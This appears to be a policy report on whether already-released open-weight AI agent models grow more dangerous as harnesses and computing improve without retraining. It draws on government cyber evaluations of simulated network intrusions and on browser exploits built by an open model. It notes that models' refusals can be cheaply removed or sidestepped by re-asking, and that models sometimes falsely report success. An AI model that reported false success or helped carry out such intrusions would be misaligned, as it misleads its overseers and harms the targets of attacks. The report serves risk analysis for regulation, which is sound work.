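# Whether a frozen stock of open AI agent models stays dangerous without further training

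## What a frozen stock is, and two views of what becomes of it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have published such models. A *restriction regime* is a law or agreement that stops the training or release of more capable agent models, meaning models that can carry out tasks on a computer largely by themselves. It affects only future models, so people keep the ones they have already downloaded. A *frozen stock* is all the open-weight models released by a given date, with their weights never changed afterwards. Opinions differ on whether such a stock would become irrelevant or keep growing more dangerous. The answer affects when a restriction should start, since every month of delay can add models that nobody can take back.

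### Weights and their release

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number, and these numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights using smaller collections of examples or by rewarding good outputs. The finished weights are stored as a file. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

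Running the finished file is called inference. The model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the text and repeats. None of this changes the weights, so every answer comes from the same numbers. *Inference compute* is the computing used to run a trained model rather than to train it, and the user of a downloaded model decides how much to use.

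The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The release need not include the training data. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, uses "open weight" only for models whose licences restrict their use and calls those without such restrictions "fully open". Licences make little difference to the question here because criminals can ignore them, so this report calls both kinds open-weight.

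Publication is irreversible because a downloaded copy works without any contact with its developer. Some releases never had a central copy to delete. The French company Mistral released its first public model as a torrent, a method by which users pass pieces of a file to one another, according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. Deleting the central copy, where one exists, has not helped much. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and removed it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had by then downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere. When the sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image generators built to imitate real people, its users organised an archiving effort and moved more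 than 5,000 of them to another host, Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that takedowns deter casual users, but they don't stop motivated ones.

The developer also gives up every control that depends on users reaching the model through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these controls as detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, such as its trained refusal of harmful requests, at little cost.

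### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To get work out of it, someone has to write software around it, called a *harness* or scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model.

An *agent* is a model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives the results and continues towards a goal. When an agent repairs a faulty program, for example, the harness puts the goal and a list of available commands in the model's input. The model writes a line of text naming one of them, such as a request to open a certain file. The harness executes the command, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the program passes its tests or the money runs out.

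*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) identifies four necessary parts and shows what goes wrong when one is missing. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can't inspect or change anything outside its own input. The third part is a way to choose what stays in the input, because the records of a long task pile up and make the useful information hard to find. The fourth is control, which consists of limits and automatic checks. Models sometimes report a success that never happened, and without a check the harness accepts the report. Designers still have many details to choose, including where the system stores its notes, how it recovers from failures, and how it divides work among several calls to a model (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

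Macedo adds that a harness requires no fine-tuning and that a good one works with many different models. So a programmer in 2030 can put weights from 2027 into a harness built after their release.

### What "without further training" rules out

A stock of models is frozen, as the term is used here, if nobody changes the weights after the release date. This rules out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation (in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one), and methods that update the weights while the agent is working. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares two ways a deployed agent can improve, through its context (the text in its input) and through its weights. Only the first is available to a frozen stock.

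Everything outside the weights can still change. Users can rewrite the harness and connect new tools. They can add *retrieval*, which fetches documents while the model runs and adds them to its input. They can also run the model on a task a thousand times and keep the best result, or move the model to faster hardware.

A few cases sit close to the line:

- *Context training.* Despite its name, this involves no training in the sense used here. In *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026), one agent attempts tasks while a second reads the record of those attempts, searches the web for missing facts and revises a database that the first agent consults. The weights stay as they were. The gains depend on the model all the same: *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which describes a similar method, concedes that where no model can extract useful lessons from experience, the context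 will not contain any.
- *Quantization.* Storing the weights with fewer bits rounds the numbers, so in a literal sense it does alter them. It teaches the model nothing, though, and counts here as a way of saving memory.
- *Modified versions.* A fine-tuned variant, including one with its refusals removed, belongs to the stock if someone published it before the cutoff date. A variant made later does not.
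- *Help from newer models.* If a harness passes the hard steps to a newer general-purpose model, the result says little about the old one, so such arrangements fall outside.

The best-known survey of the subject, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), covers techniques on both sides of this line. Some improve a trained model with no one-time computing, such as showing it a few solved examples, asking it to reason step by step, or running it as an agent. Others alter the weights. Teaching a model to use a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training, and teaching one to browse the web took about 0.01%. Because retraining of this kind takes so little computing, some real users of a frozen stock would cross the line. It is an analytical device for separating what the old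 weights can already support from what new learning would add.

### The two views

The more reassuring position, the obsolescence view, starts from the fact that old models stay the same while the technology around them improves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that better chips and algorithms let small groups reach a level of performance previously limited to the largest developers, while also carrying the largest developers past it. Unless performance hits a ceiling, the leaders keep an advantage even as capabilities spread, and they can use it for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which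 society knows what is coming and can prepare. Honest users also have reasons to move on from old models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns organisations that a strategy built on other people's open weights can reach a "dead end" if new releases cease, since the weights alone do not let anyone rebuild the model on different data or with a different design. In its strongest form, the view is that defenders can also download a published model and use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so that after some years it threatens an up-to-date target about as much as an old computer virus does.

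The opposing position, the growth view, starts from the fact that nobody has seen everything a given set of weights can do. A test of a new model shows only what it achieves with the harnesses and budgets of that month. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound. They expected that models such as GPT-4 or Llama 2 might later become significantly more capable in some areas with only minor changes to the base model. They add that regulation aimed at large training runs would miss most of these improvements, because many people can make them cheaply without a large run. Falling hardware costs also support the growth view. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that these costs fall by about 30% a year. If that continued, a fixed budget would buy almost three times as much computing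 after three years. In its strongest form, the growth view holds that these gains multiply one another, that each reaches every copy of the weights at once, and that no authority can withdraw the copies when the combined gain turns out larger than anyone expected. Toner, who favours adapting to the spread of models over trying to prevent it indefinitely, grants that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

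### Absolute and relative danger

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "dangerous", which can mean two things. *Absolute danger* is what a system can do, as measured by a fixed test. *Relative danger* is what it can do to real targets with the defenses they have at a given time. AISI's simulated computer networks, for instance, contain no active defenders, so a score on them measures absolute danger. Relative danger also depends on adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

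The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that an open model released in 2027 can break into 20 out of 100 typical company networks. By 2030 a better harness and cheaper computing would get it into 50 of those networks, had their owners left them untouched. But most owners have replaced old software in the meantime, and against 100 typical networks of 2030 the same system succeeds only 5 times. Absolute danger has risen from 20 to 50 while relative danger has fallen from 20 to 5. (A clinic still running its machines from 2027 gets no benefit from that fall.)

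A simple model holds these pieces together. Write *w* for the weights, which are constant. The harness *H*, the tools *T*, the information *I* that the agent can look up and the number of attempts *N* that a user can afford all change with the date *t*. Together they determine the *effective ceiling*, the hardest work the stock can do at a given date with the best harness, tools and budget then available:

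*E*(*t*) = *F*(*w*; *H*(*t*), *T*(*t*), *I*(*t*), *N*(*t*))

The number of attempts is the user's budget divided by the price of one attempt, so a government and a lone criminal have different ceilings with the same file. *D*(*t*) is the difficulty of harming a target given its owners' protections at date *t*, measured on the same scale as *E*. Absolute danger increases with *E*(*t*), while relative danger increases with the difference *E*(*t*) − *D*(*t*), which grows only while *E* rises faster than *D*.

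The ceiling is unlikely to fall, because users can go back to an old harness if a new one turns out worse, and the weights do not wear out. It can fall for tasks that depend on facts newer than the model's training data, or when an outside service that the agent relied on shuts down. Protection varies because banks, clinics and individuals defend themselves at different speeds and against different threats. Pilz and colleagues think that some fields, including biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that even a superior model would not make defence easy.

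The design of the restriction regime also affects *D*(*t*). If the regime bans only the release of new weights, closed developers keep training, and defenders with access to their models get better help every year. A ban on training would also stop that improvement, leaving defenders with the closed models that existed when the ban began and every protective measure that doesn't need a new model.

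## What the open models of late 2026 can already do

If restrictions had begun in the first days of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose agent model people still had would probably have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, put the weights on Hugging Face in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them to process each token. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which is still far too much for a home graphics card, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

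DeepSeek's competing model, V4.1-Flash, released in September, is much smaller. It has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it does better on benchmarks than the company's previous flagship, V4-Pro. V4-Pro is about three times as large, at 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, KV 캐시를 토큰당 890바이트로 줄이고* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers. Osawa reports in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* that an October update brought V4.1-Flash closer to the leading closed models. DeepSeek is phasing out V4-Pro on its own servers and redirects requests for it to V4.1-Flash, but downloaded copies of V4-Pro still work.

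Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models, which have led other open models in hacking. It released GLM-5.3 in August. Whether a frozen stock would include the successor, GLM-5.4, depends on the exact date of the freeze. On 23 November, Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers of its coding service but had only announced a plan to publish the weights, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). A ban on new releases that took effect that day would have excluded it. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have more user-made variants than any others, previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 in July and promised to open its weights soon, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported.

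The best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly ties for the lead on one benchmark but ranks lower when judged on real users' jobs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets agents realistic jobs at a computer's command line, Kimi's developers give it 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* places it fourth among 215 comparable models on an index of ten evaluations. It does less well in Agent Arena, which has no fixed tasks and ranks agents on long jobs that real users give them. The ranking considers whether users confirm that the job is done, whether they praise or complain, how often they have to correct the agent, and how often its commands fail. After more than 17,500 such sessions, K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall, behind twelve closed entries, 问舟 reports.

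### How to count the months

People usually express the distance between open and closed models as a *lag*, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. For a level *c*,

*L*(*c*) = *t*<sub>open</sub>(*c*) − *t*<sub>closed</sub>(*c*)

where each *t* is the date on which the first model of that kind got to *c*.

Evaluators can read *c* off a single suite of tasks, but then the result depends heavily on the suite. The alternative is an index that combines many suites. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds one with a method from school testing, which estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each exam question is from the same table of results. In the version that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes, model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>,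 and the model solves the task with probability

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall index, scaled so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves that task about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). If the weaker model solves a task 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 53% of the time.

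The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 had fallen just short of that in August 2025, with 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed it on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, which puts K2.6 five months behind. But K2.6's score could lie anywhere between 148.4 and 159.3, and because the best closed score jumps with each new release, a small change can shift the lag by months. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and the lag more than eight months. If it had scored two points higher, its match would have been GPT-5.2 and the lag a little over four months. One model's lag is therefore a rough figure, and averages are more reliable.

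Epoch AI found that the leading open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Eight points is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so judging how different the models are by the four-month lag will probably underrate the difference.

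Lags also vary by subject, though Epoch AI has found similar ones in two very different skills. Its *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability as of October 2026. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how a half-built piece of IKEA furniture fits together. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag is a large gap in performance.

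### Breaking into a simulated company

The most detailed public evaluation of open models as attackers comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, it used two kinds of test to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to do them. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared average success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,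 which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Using these 70 tasks let AISI compare the results with older ones. When it ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

A real intrusion takes more than skill at single steps, because the attacker has to get from one machine to the next and keep track of what has already worked. The second test, "The Last Ones", requires this in a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent begins with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

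AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run and plotted the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. The graph shows both how quickly a model advances and how far it gets. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11. It then stalled, finishing about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't reach the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber work in its day.

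How dangerous a frozen stock remains depends heavily on why GLM-5.2 stalled, and AISI says the graphs can't show the reason. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, in which case better software around the same weights may not help much. Or it may have lost track of a long job, a failure that a harness with better notes and checks is meant to prevent. AISI also gives these results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks.

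The test was easier than a real break-in because the network had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and it thinks its results "likely slightly" underestimate their maximum capabilities. The models' trained refusals hardly hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI asked again.

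In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Each attack needs only one click from the victim. The model worked from Mozilla's security fixes, which become public before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study them to find the original flaw. The attacks work only until users update, but they target real software rather than an artificial network with nobody guarding it.

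### Where the gap is narrow and where it is wide

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, also from July, agrees with AISI that the model's cyber capability is about the level of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. Across all subjects, CAISI finds a longer lag of six months, placing GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The individual scores, in per cent, are more informative than either lag.

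| Benchmark | Work tested | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on flaws in a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | Hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing reported bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
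| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Open and closed models score almost equally well on exam questions, partly because all four models are near the maximum score. The gap is large on long practical tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench and 2.7 times as high on ExploitBench. A stock frozen in July 2026 would have included a model that answered science questions about as well as the best closed models but was much worse at completing long, difficult tasks.

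CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

GLM-5.3 shows a similar contrast. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai let it practise finding security flaws during training and then reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where the model must also build the attack. A lead on one benchmark is consistent with the half-year lag that Epoch AI finds when it combines several.

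### Difficulty in hours of expert work

A 2026 Lyptus Research study of offensive cyber tasks measured models' abilities by how long the tasks take a human expert, which is more tangible than an index score. Ten professional security testers helped set the times for a new collection of 291 tasks, and the researchers added seven existing benchmarks. For each model, starting with GPT-2 from 2019, they found the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. These are the times a human expert needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

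Among models released since 2024, the length of task they could manage doubled every 5.7 months. The study also put GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. If the length doubles every *T* months, a model *L* months behind manages tasks 2<sup>−*L*/*T*</sup> times as long as the leader's, which here is one half. So when the best closed models managed half a day of expert work, an open model on this trend would have managed about a quarter of a day, with an even chance of failing.

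The same lag leaves a smaller gap in task length when progress is slower. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 9.8 months, and at that slower pace a model 5.7 months behind would manage tasks about two thirds as long as the leader's.

AISI's 20-hour simulated network is more than six times as long as the tasks that Opus 4.6 completes half the time, so it is not surprising that models of that class got only part of the way through. AISI warns against extending its results to other subjects, and the same caution applies to task lengths measured in hacking. An open model that can do a quarter-day of security work might manage longer or shorter tasks in accounting or laboratory planning.

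### Why a lag is not a ceiling

GLM-5.2's July scores are also lower bounds on what it can achieve. CAISI ran most of its agent tasks with a standard, fairly plain harness and a limit of 500,000 or 1 million tokens, weighted by type. It says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget. A short instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out an answer changed a school mathematics score by 5 to 10%.

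The estimated lag of four months could still be right, because CAISI gave the closed models the same plain harness, and a better one might improve both kinds of model equally. The open model would then be more capable than CAISI measured, and its absolute danger depends on that capability rather than on the lag.

Over time, a frozen model can fall further behind closed models and still become able to do more. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber capability when it came out in June 2026. If closed developers keep improving their models and nobody changes GLM-5.2's weights, it will be about 40 months behind in June 2029. By then, three years of work on harnesses may well get it past step 11 of the same simulated attack.

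Past lags are also an unreliable guide to when open models will match a level that closed models have only just reached. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI says its lag estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

This follows from the definition of the lag, because *L*(*c*) has no value until an open model has reached *c*. Suppose that open models have been four months behind for years, and that on 1 April a closed model gains in one day what normally takes a year. On 2 April the best open model is still as good as the closed models of early December, so the lag is still four months. It starts to grow only in August, when open models have caught up with everything that came before the jump, and only if they can't match the jump itself.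 Until then, the lag doesn't show whether open models can match the jump, which is what people most want to know.

How fast open developers follow probably depends on what caused the jump. They may copy a new training method quickly once they understand it, but matching a far larger training run would require chips they may not have. Their decisions about when to publish also matter. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards.

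A regime's starting date matters most around such jumps. In quiet periods, a few months' delay adds somewhat better models to the stock. A delay that lets an open model catch up with a jump adds much more. On ExploitBench, an open model that caught up with Mythos Preview would score 57.2%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2, before anyone had improved the harness.

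## How a better harness raises an unchanged model

A better harness can prevent many failures that don't come from a lack of skill, such as running out of room for text, repeating a command that has already failed, or doing the work but never saving the file. It usually adds little when the model lacks the skill for a task, which may be why GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated network. The gains are large when the old harness was crude but small when it was already good, and a study of 35 successive versions of one harness found no clear improvement.

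### What each part repairs

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, points out that it is hard to credit a gain to one part of a harness because the parts depend on one another. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, addressed this by building a simple harness and changing one part at a time. They ran it with three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral-Medium-3.5. The tasks were the 500 bug repairs of SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench.

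Instructions can correct a model's bad working habits. In one setting, the harness had the model write a plan and keep it up to date. This cut the share of bug-repair runs that the smallest Nemotron ended before editing any file from 68.6% to 27.8%, and raised its success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest Nemotron hardly ever stopped that early. Its plan mainly reduced repeated checking near the end, which lowered the cost by about 30% and the success rate by two percentage points.

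The tool interface turns the model's text into actions, and it causes failures when it doesn't match what the model learned in training. The smallest Nemotron's success rate was 25.2% with ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, but 10.2% with only a command line. It kept calling tools from its training that the command-line harness lacked, and 66% of its command-line runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. For the largest Nemotron, switching to only a command line raised the success rate from 65.8% to 69.4% and halved the cost, because the model could combine several operations in one command.

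Context management keeps a run from stopping when the model runs out of room for text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and every file it opens and every test it runs adds more. With a 32,000-token window and no management, 78.7% of bug-repair runs filled the window and stopped. Fan and colleagues tried several remedies, such as replacing old command outputs with a short note or having the model summarise the older text. Averaged over the remedies and the four models, the success rate rose by 35.7 percentage points. With a 128,000-token window, few runs overflowed and the gain shrank to 2.7 points. The remedies kept runs going for longer but didn't change much about how the models worked.

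In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model from Alibaba. The improved harness shortened old tool results and broke up loops. With a 20,480-token window, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, but the difference was close to zero with a 262,144-token window. The improved harness therefore matters most on modest hardware, where memory limits the length of the input, and for jobs long enough to fill even a large window.

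Memory is meant to bring back details that have dropped out of the input. Fan and colleagues stored each removed output in a file and gave the model a tool to fetch it. The models rarely used it. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no run called it, and success rates were no better than when the harness threw the old outputs away.

Automatic checks catch errors that the model would otherwise build on. Fan and colleagues' harness blocks edits to any file the model hasn't read. After each edit to a Python program, it also checks for syntax errors and undefined names and adds any it finds to the model's input. These checks stayed on in every test, so the study didn't measure how much they contribute.

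Retry and stopping rules deal with an agent that is stuck. The same harness issues a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Lewis describes how the harness got a model unstuck during a repair of the web framework Django. The model had been repeating itself and had gone seven turns without changing any code, so the harness inserted a message telling it to stop and try another approach. Later in the run, when the record had grown long, the harness cut one early result from 26,684 characters to 512 in the model's input and kept the full copy on disk. Lewis tested the shortening, the loop detection and some safeguards for commands together, so their separate effects are unknown.

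In Fan and colleagues' study, planning and ready-made tools helped the weakest model far more consistently than the others. This is a reason to expect less from these two parts of the harness when they are added to the best models in a frozen stock, which matter most for the upper limit of what the stock can do.

### A model that edits its own harness

Finding such repairs by hand is slow because each model fails in different ways. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model find them itself. Its weights stay fixed, and no stronger model or human engineer helps with the edits. The starting harness has a short set of instructions and basic tools for files and commands. Before the first round, the researchers split the tasks into a working set and a held-out set, and the model can study records only from the working set.

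Each round begins with the model attempting the tasks. In one run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a small program that extracts data from a file. It wrote the program, ran into errors while editing it, kept retrying the edits, and finally deleted it. The checker found no program and marked the task as failed.

The system then labels each failure from the working set with the reason the checker gave, how the agent's behaviour contributed to it, and the habit behind that behaviour. It groups two failures together only if all three labels match. The checker's reason alone would be a poor guide, since a file may be missing because the agent deleted it or because the agent spent the whole run exploring.

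Next, the same model receives the groups, a list of the harness parts it may change, and a record of earlier edits. It proposes several small edits, each aimed at one habit. For Qwen3.5, one edit added a message after tool errors telling the model to create any missing file immediately.

Finally, the system tests each edited harness on both sets. Write *P*<sub>in</sub>(*h*) for the number of passes on the working set with harness *h*, and *P*<sub>out</sub>(*h*) for the number on the held-out set. An edit that turns *h* into *h*′ survives if

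*P*<sub>in</sub>(*h*′) ≥ *P*<sub>in</sub>(*h*) and *P*<sub>out</sub>(*h*′) ≥ *P*<sub>out</sub>(*h*),

and at least one of the two numbers has gone up. The system merges the surviving edits and starts the next round. With the edited harness, Qwen3.5 again ran into trouble on the extraction task, but this time it recreated the program, corrected it and checked the output before stopping.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three open models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out errands. The held-out success rates, in per cent, before and after were:

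| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 90 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The large Terminal-Bench gains rest on very few tasks. The researchers used 64 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, leaving out those that need images or unreliable websites. The percentages correspond to 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each. Out of 42 attempts, MiniMax M2.5 therefore went from 17 successes to 26, Qwen3.5 from 10 to 16, and GLM-5 from 18 to 24. Chance alone can easily move a score by several successes in 42 attempts.

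The held-out tasks also helped decide which edits were kept, so an edit that scored well on them by luck was more likely to stay. And since the rule throws out any edit that lowers either score, a decline in any of the nine combinations would have been surprising. The AppWorld results are the most convincing, because GLM-5's gain of almost 37 points on 90 held-out tasks is far too large to be luck. The edits kept there dealt with retrieving all the relevant records from an app and recognising when an errand was complete.

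For a frozen stock, the method matters more than the exact numbers, because someone who holds GLM-5's weights in 2030 could run this loop without any newer model. They would need computing time and a set of tasks whose results a program can check.

### Harnesses written by a stronger model

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though it used a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its system also analyzes failed runs and edits the harness, but it uses separate sets of tasks for learning, for choosing the best harness, and for a single final evaluation. These sets come from different sources. For the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the system learned from one project, chose between harnesses on two others, and was tested on three more.

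On the final test, the success rate rose from 37.3% to 46.9%. It rose from 53.0% to 62.0% on GAIA2, where the agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone, and from 40.0% to 50.0% on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. When Park and colleagues repeated the procedure on GAIA2, the new harness reached only 58.6%, so some of the gain depends on which edits the search finds. A harness tuned by experts had already reached 47.5% on the Terminal-Bench tasks, so the automatic search improved on it by one task.

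The edits had to be selected carefully. Without the second set of tasks and the review of what each edit had broken, the success rate on GAIA2 was 50.6%, lower than with the original harness. One bad edit changed a message tool that the agent used constantly, which disrupted many unrelated tasks.

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, reports larger gains on weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote harness edits for three other models, and the success rate rose by an average of 14.5 points over 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, went from 53% to 97% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. But the team measured success on the same tasks it had used for tuning, reported the best round of each run, and counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The average is therefore better read as an upper limit on the gain to expect on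 new tasks.

*HarnessX* shows that repeated edits to a harness can stop helping or even lower performance. Qwen3.5-9B levelled off at about 37% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that take several steps. It reached 41.7% only when the team also trained the weights, which a frozen stock rules out. GPT-5.4 began at 73.8% on the same benchmark and had fallen to 49.5% by the end of 15 rounds, because edits that helped with some tasks hurt others. When the team kept several versions of the harness and sent each task to the one that had worked best for it, the score reached 87.4%. A customer service agent for a telecoms company received one new reminder in each of five successive rounds. A sixth reminder contradicted some of the earlier ones, and compliance with the company's rules fell from 94.7% to 80.7%.

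A stock of models is still frozen if a strong model writes a harness for an old one, because the old weights still do the whole task. Under a regime that bans only new releases, ever stronger closed models could write harnesses for the old open ones. One such harness might work for several models. The harness that Park and colleagues' system built for Opus 4.6 also raised the GAIA2 score of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.6 points.

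### Converting the gain into training compute

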